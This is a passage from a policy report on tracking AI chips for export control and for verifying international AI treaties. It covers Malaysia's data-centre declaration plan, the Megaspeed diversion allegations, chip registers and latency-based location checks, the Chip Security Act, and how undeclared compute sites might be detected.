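chips present = chips imported − chips re-exported with a permit − chips scrapped

The 2025 rule provides data only on re-exports. On 1 December 2026 Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had also called on Nvidia to be open about its customers. The new law would provide the missing import data, at least for chips that arrive after it takes effect.

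### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Johari explained the plan by saying that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and re-exported them. Public suspicion has centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials have been investigating since 2024, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Megaspeed bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. That would buy about 63,000 GB300s and their equipment at the price IREN agreed with Dell, but Megaspeed has not published how many chips it owns or which models.

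One allegation is that chips left Malaysia for China. A separate allegation, from *The New York Times*, is that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which could use them remotely. If so, the chips would have stayed where the importer said they were, and a declaration of imports would have shown nothing wrong.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said BIS, MITI and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. MITI disputes part of this, saying in CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* that its visits were routine monitoring and that it has "never cleared" either company. Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its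 compliance.

None of the inquiries had published a finding by early December 2026:

| Authority | State of its inquiry |
|---|---|
| MITI and Malaysian customs | Since 13 November, checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips and, if so, whether it did so legally |
| Malaysian police | Investigating since April 2025 whether Malaysia served as a transit hub; the home minister has not said whether Megaspeed or Speedmatrix is a subject |
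| Singapore police | Investigating whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another destination, contrary to the companies' declarations |
| US Justice Department | Investigating Megaspeed, according to Bloomberg |
| BIS | Has put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List |

Companies on the Entity List need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, and BIS will normally refuse one. BIS can list a company because it sees a risk of diversion, so a listing does not mean BIS has found that diversion took place. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia records little about imports, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

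*The New York Times* used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix in the year to June 2025. Part of Malaysia's difficulty may be that no agency has put such records together.

### What a colocation landlord can know

MITI describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A law requiring data centres to declare the GPUs they import could miss such chips, because a colocation landlord may import none itself and could truthfully declare zero even if its tenants had installed large numbers of GPUs.

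Landlords may also be unable to name the final user. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users of the computing capacity", and that confidentiality agreements bind most data centre operators. A statute would normally override these agreements, but landlords still couldn't report information that tenants never gave them.

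The alleged arrangement in Johor would have involved such a chain, with YTL as the landlord, Speedmatrix as the tenant and Alibaba as the user, according to *The New York Times*. YTL Power called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. YTL says that it supplies space, power, cooling and connectivity, and that the US remote-access rule does not affect its colocation services. A landlord that supplies only those things would find it hard to report how its tenants' customers use the chips.

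Suppose that a German cloud company buys 10,000 H100s. A Malaysian distributor imports them and delivers them to a hall that the German company rents in Johor. A drug company in Seoul then rents the computing power. Each party could report something different:

| Party | Could report | Probably could not report |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Models, serial numbers, quantity and delivery address | What happened after delivery |
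| Landlord | The tenant, the hall and its monthly electricity use | How many chips are working, or for whom |
| Chip owner | Its inventory, the location of each server and its direct customers | Its customers' own clients |
| User | How much computing time it rents, and why | Serial numbers, or perhaps even which building it is using |

The German company knows the most about the chips, but the plan requires the data centre to declare them. Malaysia could require landlords to collect an inventory from every tenant and pass it on. A landlord could not check an inventory without opening the tenant's racks, so it would make sense for the tenant to sign the declaration and be liable for errors.

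### Comparing imports with electricity use

With both figures, officials could check whether a data centre uses enough electricity for the chips it has declared. *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware) argues that this could reveal suspicious discrepancies, but that counting chips accurately from power use alone is "virtually impossible".

The 10,000 H100s in Johor illustrate both points. At the density of Microsoft's SAT14 site, each H100 accounts for about 1.46 kilowatts of IT power, so the batch needs 14.6 MW. With total power at 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power and an average load of 60 to 80% of capacity, the hall should draw somewhere between:

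14.6 × 1.2 × 0.6 = 10.5 MW

14.6 × 1.4 × 0.8 = 16.4 MW

The same calculation gives a range for smaller numbers of chips:

| H100s in the hall | Average draw (MW) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.5 to 16.4 |
| 9,000 | 9.5 to 14.7 |
| 6,400 | 6.7 to 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

If only 1,000 of the declared chips were in the hall, the meter would show less than a sixth of the lowest expected figure, and the shortfall would be obvious. If 1,000 were missing, a reading of 12 MW would be consistent with both the declared number and the actual one. About 3,600 chips would have to be missing before the reading was certain to fall below the expected range. Their combined TPP would be nearly five times the 12 million at which the US remote-access rule begins to apply.

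Estimating the number of chips from power draw is less precise still. An average draw of 12 MW could come from 7,300 to 11,400 H100s or from 4,800 to 7,500 GB300s. An official who knew the chips were H100s but simply divided 14.6 MW by their rated power of 700 watts would get about 20,900 chips, more than twice the true number.

Separate meters for the computers would remove the uncertainty about cooling and lower the figure of 3,600 chips to about 2,500. The tenant's hall would also need its own meter, because on a campus that averages 50 MW, other tenants arriving or leaving could change the total power draw by as much as the whole batch of chips would.

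The comparison also has to use metered consumption rather than reserved capacity. Choy's *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (2025) reported that Malaysian data centres were using less than half of their declared electricity demand in November 2025. The government has since required them to reach 85% of their declared maximum, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent 'phantom' power demand by data centers* (2026), and Johari plans to bill them for power they reserve but don't use. Those measures should narrow the gap between reserved capacity and metered consumption.

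A low electricity reading can have an innocent cause, such as the usual delay in installing new chips. Chips also draw the same power wherever their users are, so a normal reading doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, and electricity data could not settle the allegation about Alibaba.

Import declarations would be more useful than electricity data when an old data centre is converted to AI use. Based on rack figures from ISIS Malaysia, a think tank, an owner who replaced eight ordinary racks with one AI rack might use no more electricity than before. The owner would still have to declare the new GPUs, provided the duty to declare continued after the site was approved.

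### What the plan leaves open

Johari has not specified whether data centres must declare chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites. But he has offered to confirm to US authorities which data centres are using particular chips, which he could not do with only a total for each site. If a data centre declared 10,000 GPUs and inspectors found 10,000, they would still need serial numbers to confirm that they were the same GPUs.

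He also has not explained when a data centre must update its declaration. Large amounts of capacity can move between tenants quickly. Bloomberg reported that in February 2026 Bridge Data Centres told lenders it had reassigned 68.4 MW, previously meant for Megaspeed, to another cloud company. A tenant's ownership can also change. Megaspeed listed MSFusion, another Malaysian company on the Entity List, as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's sole shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands. MSFusion now denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed.

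Malaysia could extend one existing reporting channel. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) describes six-monthly reports that some newly approved projects send to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, mainly to show that they meet a local content requirement. Adding a chip inventory to these reports would be simple, but it would miss any batch that arrived and left between two reports. The government could instead require notice whenever chips leave a building, including when they go to another Malaysian data centre and need no export permit.

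It is also unclear who would see the declarations. Tan recommends a secure and confidential system that protects commercial information, but Johari told Parliament that officials wanted the names of Nvidia's customers partly to create records in a public registry. Data centres would probably be more reluctant to give full answers if their tenants' names were published.

How the law treats chips already in Malaysia may matter most in the first few years. If it covers only future imports, the 55 operating data centres would not have to declare the chips they have already installed, including any Speedmatrix brought in. An initial inventory would cover these chips, but the government has not announced one.

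## Registers of individual chips and checks on their location

Malaysia's plan would make data centres declare the chips inside them. A chip register would instead list each chip by serial number, along with the building that houses it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a "chip owner directory" of this kind as part of a system for checking compliance with agreed rules on large training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips, so they would need a complete list to draw from.

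A later proposal suggests that the list could be kept by OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), an international non-profit body that would record AI chips, their owners and the companies that rent them. OHGOOD remains a proposal, but seven of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 included a chip location register. The eighth would track how many chips the factories make, but not where the chips go afterwards.

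### The life of a register entry

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a register that BIS would keep, and several ways to check it. Together with the two earlier proposals, their paper suggests a record like this:

| Event | Who reports it | How to check the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Factory or chip designer | Count wafers and finished chips at the plant |
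| First sale | Seller and buyer | Compare both reports with shipping papers |
| Installation | Owner | Have the running chip sign a message |
| Rental | Cloud company | Audit the capacity it provides to customers |
| Move | Owner | Inspect the new address or test the chip's location |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Have the buyer prove possession |
| Failure | Owner | Examine the dead chip |
| Destruction or loss | Owner | Investigate if many chips are involved |

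A chip's register entry is most reliable at the start, because few factories make these chips. Shavit estimates that fewer than two dozen could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer in 2023, and suggests filming their key machines. Tracking gets harder when the silicon wafers go to a larger number of plants to be cut up and packaged. Shavit would make the most recent holder responsible for any that went missing.

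A chip may then pass through several companies before anyone switches it on. Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors, and the distributors mostly sell to resellers. A seller can't prove that it no longer has a chip, so OHGOOD would require the buyer to confirm each transfer. Otherwise, a seller could claim to have passed on chips it still held. The buyer can prove possession by having the chip sign a message with its built-in cryptographic key. Resellers that never unpack the servers would confirm only the paperwork.

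OHGOOD would allow about seven days to report a sale or the start of a rental, so a customer who rented chips for an afternoon would finish long before the report was due. It would record owners first and possibly add precise locations later, so at first an owner that moved chips between its own buildings would have nothing to report. BIS's monthly export reports have the same gap.

Owners could try to hide the diversion of chips by reporting them as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and a claim of 1,000 failures would attract attention. The rate might be higher at a site that uses its chips more heavily.

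OHGOOD might also collect a deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's price and return it in five yearly instalments to the chip's current owner. For a $40,000 chip, each instalment would be $400, probably too little to deter a smuggler. But if an instalment went unclaimed, investigators would have the chip's serial number and last known owner.

The main check on all these entries is random sampling. Under Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a hall in Johor are missing, too few to be sure of noticing on the electricity meter. Each randomly chosen chip has a 90% chance of being there. The chance that 22 chosen chips are all there is:

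0.9^22 = 0.098, or about 10%

Twenty-two requests would have a 90% chance of exposing the loss. If only 100 chips were missing, the same chance would require about 230 requests. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already swap out faulty chips. However, their figures are for A100s and H100s, and a single chip may be harder to remove from a liquid-cooled GB300 rack.

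### Why a register suits converted sites

Suppose a cloud company moves 2,000 H100s from a rented hall in Frankfurt to a former bitcoin mine in northern Sweden. A list of sites by power would show the same megawatts for the mine as before. In a register that included locations, 2,000 entries would change address and keep their model, owner and history. An official could add up the entries and find that the mine's AI compute had risen from zero to 2,000 H100e, without guessing the chip type from the power supply. For HIVE's 32 MW building in Boden, a register could replace a very wide estimate with the actual number of chips.

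A chip register would also work where the building and the chips have different owners, since the chip owner must report. An official could add up the same entries by building, company or group of linked sites, so the owner of five converted mines could not stay below a threshold just because each mine was small.

A register of owners and addresses would not show what the chips are doing. It would have recorded Anthropic's takeover of the capacity at Colossus 1 only if it also included rentals.

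### Old chips, hidden sales and false entries

The largest gap is the chips sold before the register starts. In 2023 Shavit put these at hundreds of thousands, many without the security features that the system needs, and warned that governments might be unable even to find them. The world's stock is now roughly 32 million H100e, and some of it has no owner that outsiders can name. If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year and nobody retires old chips, a register that began today with new chips only would cover this share of it:

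After one year: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.6 = 62%

After two years: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.6² = 85%

The remaining 15% would be the same 32 million H100e, far more than a large training run needs. A compulsory inventory would bring in most of the old chips, but an owner who wanted to hide some could leave them out. At least the newer ones could be checked remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the H100 already has secure hardware that could be used to confirm its location.

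People who resell chips illegally won't report the sale, so a register would keep listing the chips under their last reported owner until someone asked to see them. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through university purchases and via Southeast Asia. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what later owners do unless the companies knew a reseller planned to divert the chips.

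A register also has to define an AI chip, and chip designers can work around the definition. Nvidia made the H20 to stay within US export limits, so a register that used the 2023 limits would have left out the H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. A very broad definition would cover gaming hardware and its private owners. OHGOOD would stop tracking chips once they reached low-risk buyers, but it would audit retailers that sold large numbers to them.

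Even an inspection can confirm a false register entry. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the real servers were gone and inspectors saw non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a register would have found nothing wrong. Asking a running chip to sign a message is a much better test, because a replica doesn't have the signing key.

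### Timing a chip's reply

The same signature can help locate a chip. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, as Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

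Suppose that an owner has registered a chip in Johor, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most this far from the server:

200,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 400 km

The true distance must be shorter, because the 4 milliseconds include the chip's own processing time and any detours in the network. A radio link can be faster than fibre, and at the full speed of light the limit would be 600 km. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, so the chip is not in China. But Kuala Lumpur, part of Sumatra and Singapore are within 400 km, so this one reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

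Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. In tests described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), this method located an Nvidia B200 to within 44 km. With 167 landmarks, it placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false locations tested. The precision depends mainly on the distance to the nearest trustworthy landmark.

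An error of 44 km is too large to identify a building. The first two Colossus buildings in Memphis are 13 km apart, which corresponds to about 0.13 milliseconds on a round trip. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment can easily add a longer delay than that. Delay checks can therefore usually confirm a region, and often a country, but they may not confirm the country near a border such as the one between Singapore and Johor. The street address has to come from the owner's entry, and someone has to visit to confirm it.

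A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply proves little because the operator can add delay on purpose. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that cheating can only lengthen the delay, which would make the chip look suspiciously far away. Avellar and Grunewald disagree because a private high-speed cable could make a chip appear closer than it is. Such a cable could fool an inspector who estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one who uses the speed of light to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

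Someone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements. If someone extracted a chip's key, a computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. The method also can't find a chip that is in a crate, switched off or disconnected from the internet, so it would miss diversions during shipping. Even so, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the method as harder to fake than GPS readings or internet addresses.

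Checking chips' locations should also be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same research, now allow up to $1 million for the chips' software alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 160 GB300s with their equipment, at the price IREN agreed with Dell.

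### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory for exported chips through the Chip Security Act. Introduced in May 2025, the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the act to the final defence bill with few changes. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

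The best guide to what it will contain is the version that the Act's House sponsor offered in June (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a timed reply to a landmark server or another method that Commerce accepts. An American company that kept continuous control of its chips could instead certify that none were missing.

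The June text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end-user of each covered chip. That would be a chip register for everywhere except the United States, where the Act would not apply. The requirement for a security mechanism would apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already running in Johor might not need one until its owner sold it. Commerce's power to verify ownership and location is broader and seems to include chips that have already left the United States.

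### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers software that could do part of this work. According to NVIDIA (2026), customers of its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service install a small open-source program on their servers. The program sends Nvidia's cloud service an inventory of the GPUs and data on their condition, and can check that each chip is genuine. IREN was among the early testers. The software can also use network delays to estimate where chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

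Customers could originally choose whether to install Nvidia's chip-tracking software, which made it weak against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By comparison, the Colossus 1 data centre alone has about 230,000 GPUs.

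Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company also has a commercial reason not to investigate closely, because it could lose a customer by exposing a diversion. As recently as October, Nvidia called the known diversion of its chips "insignificant", according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

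### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says that Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Nvidia has since decided to impose tracking on its customers, which makes the association's objection hard to defend, at least for Nvidia's newer chips.

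The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the June text, which says only that the Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or anything else that meaningfully weakens a chip's security. The text does not stop Commerce from using other powers to require them.

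The Washington Examiner article answers privacy concerns by saying that companies would have to report only suspected diversions. But the June text would also let Commerce demand the information it needs for its record of locations and end-users. OHGOOD would go further and make the whole register public by default, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with the locations of nuclear reactors. Few Texas developers would let the grid operator publish even their energy and water use, so chip owners would probably fight a public register. A confidential register with published national totals seems more realistic.

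The checks look inexpensive. According to Infobae, a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that timed replies were the cheapest of the main options. Lost sales could matter much more. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the Act to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact.

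The article also points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures are weak evidence against tracking, because the United States already restricts what Nvidia can sell in China. The satellite comparison is more relevant to buyers in places like Malaysia or Brazil, who can still choose American chips and may not want a foreign government to know where those chips are.

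Such buyers may also fear that tracking will lead to remote control. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip, and the Act would not require that ability. However, Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online.

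## Treaty proposals and the search for undeclared sites

Registers and location checks work for chips that someone has already listed, but a treaty to limit AI training would also have to cover unlisted chips, in countries whose governments don't trust one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in full, with articles, thresholds and deadlines, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building such AI, for decades if necessary.

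The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's presumption. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would have to put every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility they had declared to the coalition.

### Why sixteen chips

The figure of 16 comes mainly from training time. At half their eight-bit peak, 16 H100s perform:

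16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

Sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, which Scher and colleagues consider slow enough to make a banned run impractical. They also wanted a limit that would not affect hobbyists, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, but think it might have to fall to eight.

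Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary eight-chip servers. A single server with eight B300s, at about 2.5 H100e each, totals about 20 H100e and would exceed the limit by itself.

The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, which would catch slow chips. Nvidia's H20 has 96 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, so an owner's fourteenth H20 would cross this limit. If only speed counted, the owner could have 106 H20s before crossing the threshold.

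Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Chips running two halves of a training run would therefore count together even if the links between them were slow, whereas under the 2023 US order they could have counted separately.

### What owners would have to do

The treaty would bind governments, which would have to impose its duties on owners by law. Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network links. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Any move would need 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction,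 so an owner could not remove chips from the register by reporting them broken.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but they would become monitored facilities. The former mine at Marble, with 79,000 H100e, would probably keep its chips but have inspectors and cameras. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them to larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The plan is less definite about sizes in between, such as the 2,000 GPUs that HIVE plans for Boden.

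Suppose a company has put 100 H100s in each of 40 small converted buildings, for a total of 4,000 H100e. Under the 2023 US order it would have had nothing to report, but under the draft it would have to declare all 40 sites and then empty them. If it had chosen the buildings for their cheap electricity, it would lose that advantage too. Governments might compensate such owners by buying their chips or subsidising their power.

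Under the draft, governments should avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Separate mining and AI halls, like those at Childress, might be acceptable, but an ordinary data centre with one rack of GB300s (about 180 H100e) might have to remove it. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the hardware could cause more trouble than monitoring it in place.

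Colocation could also make owners subject to the treaty when each is below the limit. If four tenants have ten H100s each in the same hall, the 40 chips could count together under the draft's definition, which includes chips that are "physically co-located". Someone would have to add up the tenants' chips, and a landlord may not know how many there are.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters, even by the plan's own timetable. Under an appendix to the draft, authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years to find the rest.

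### Thresholds in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence at or above 10^17 operations per second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* at or above 10^18. Al Ramiah and colleagues set a limit only for training runs. The table converts the thresholds using the H100's peak eight-bit speed and the power density of Microsoft's SAT14 site. At sixteen bits, the two speed thresholds would correspond to twice as many chips.

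| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts above | H100s | IT power (kW) | Training ban (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | 16 | 23 | 10^24 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 per second | 50 | 74 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 per second | 500 | 740 | 10^27 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not set | – | – | 10^25 |

All three starting points are below the 1 MW at which EIA's proposed survey begins. Miotti would also prohibit the activity above 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre above 10^20. The 2023 US order required only a report at Aguirre's limit.

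### Checking a first declaration

Suppose a country joins the treaty and declares 800,000 H100e. Inspectors could start with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors. If these show deliveries of 1 million H100e, and the country can document exports or destruction of 50,000, then 150,000 are missing from the declaration. The records often don't show where the missing hardware is. Some may be in warehouses, and a dealer may have sold some abroad without telling anyone.

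Electricity records and satellite images can suggest where to look for undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues propose visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre, since smelters use similar amounts of power. Bitcoin mines should be visited too, because a mine converted into a data centre can keep its substation and power contract. Satellite images can also help check declarations. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, used them to find that the data centre in Ajman was months behind its developer's announcements.

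An inspector then has to go inside, where racks and cooling equipment make a large data centre obvious. Staff and suppliers may also report chips that their employer or government did not declare. The draft would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting and would offer them and their families asylum.

The checks differ in how much they depend on the country under suspicion. The sizes in the table are Scher and colleagues' judgements of where each check is still very useful to foreign inspectors, not test results. The last column draws partly on Koopmanschap and Barten.

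| Check | Smallest cluster (H100e) | Does the host country have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory declaration | 16 | Yes |
| Production and sales records | 16 | Not for records held abroad |
| Inspection | 100 | Yes |
| Satellite images | 10,000 | No |
| Aerial photographs | 10,000 | Yes, to use its airspace |
| Electricity records | 10,000 | Yes, because its utilities hold them |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Not to receive a report, but yes to protect the person at home |

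The figure for whistleblowers seems optimistic. A cluster of 16 H100s needs hardly any staff, so the only people who could report it may be those who set it up.

Countries could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But every member of the Executive Council must consent to an inspection, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would learn something from the refusal, but it still wouldn't know whether the site held chips.

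### Six layers, and one that works without permission

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, so that a failure in one need not ruin the whole system:

- security features built into the chips, which record what they do
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips for analysis
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing
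- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Intelligence work is the only one of the six that Baker and colleagues describe as possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation. Network taps and sensors need someone to install them, so they can't help with a building that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. They also think people will still be able to circumvent the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology.

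Baker and colleagues' scheme is for activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The draft treaty covers even a single modern server. Verification that works at the larger scale may not be feasible or tolerable for 16 chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods and sets a useful standard for all such checks, which is that they should give reliable warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. Satellite images can give early enough warning of a new campus that takes a year to build, but they are less likely to do so for a refit as fast as the one in Memphis.

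Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogue 37 mechanisms and conclude that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while tens of thousands of data centres exist and most have no AI chips. Several sites can also train one model together. They think searches might work if a treaty applied only to very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips.

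Their simplest scheme needs no new technology, but it would work only with the host's permission. Countries declare their sites, inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras monitor the doors between visits. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to report their own location securely, even against a hostile state, were at least two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI work within a few years in data centres that inspectors can enter, if they made a serious effort to install special hardware and build a shared data centre for confidential checks.

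### How small a site can searchers find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, if the sites are not deliberately concealed. Detection weakens sharply below that size.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared data centre. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower is therefore a more useful clue at a compact new building than at a converted factory.

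A 1 MW site usually uses an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the computers fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, not counting other businesses with a steady load of that size.

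The next table shows how long a site of each of these sizes would take to break the proposed training bans if it ran at half its peak eight-bit computing speed.

| Site (H100e) | Approximate power (MW) | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers | 12 days | 32 years |
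| 100 | 0.1 | Packaged air conditioning | 117 days | 320 years |

Current detection methods are fairly well suited to enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to reach that limit. They are not suited to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 H100e could break in under two weeks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore has to rely on sales records, inspections and informants to find small sites, with satellites as a check on the largest.

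A site just under 10 MW will also hold more computing power as chips improve. The draft would slow this growth by restricting research into more efficient AI chips.

### The evidence for 10 MW

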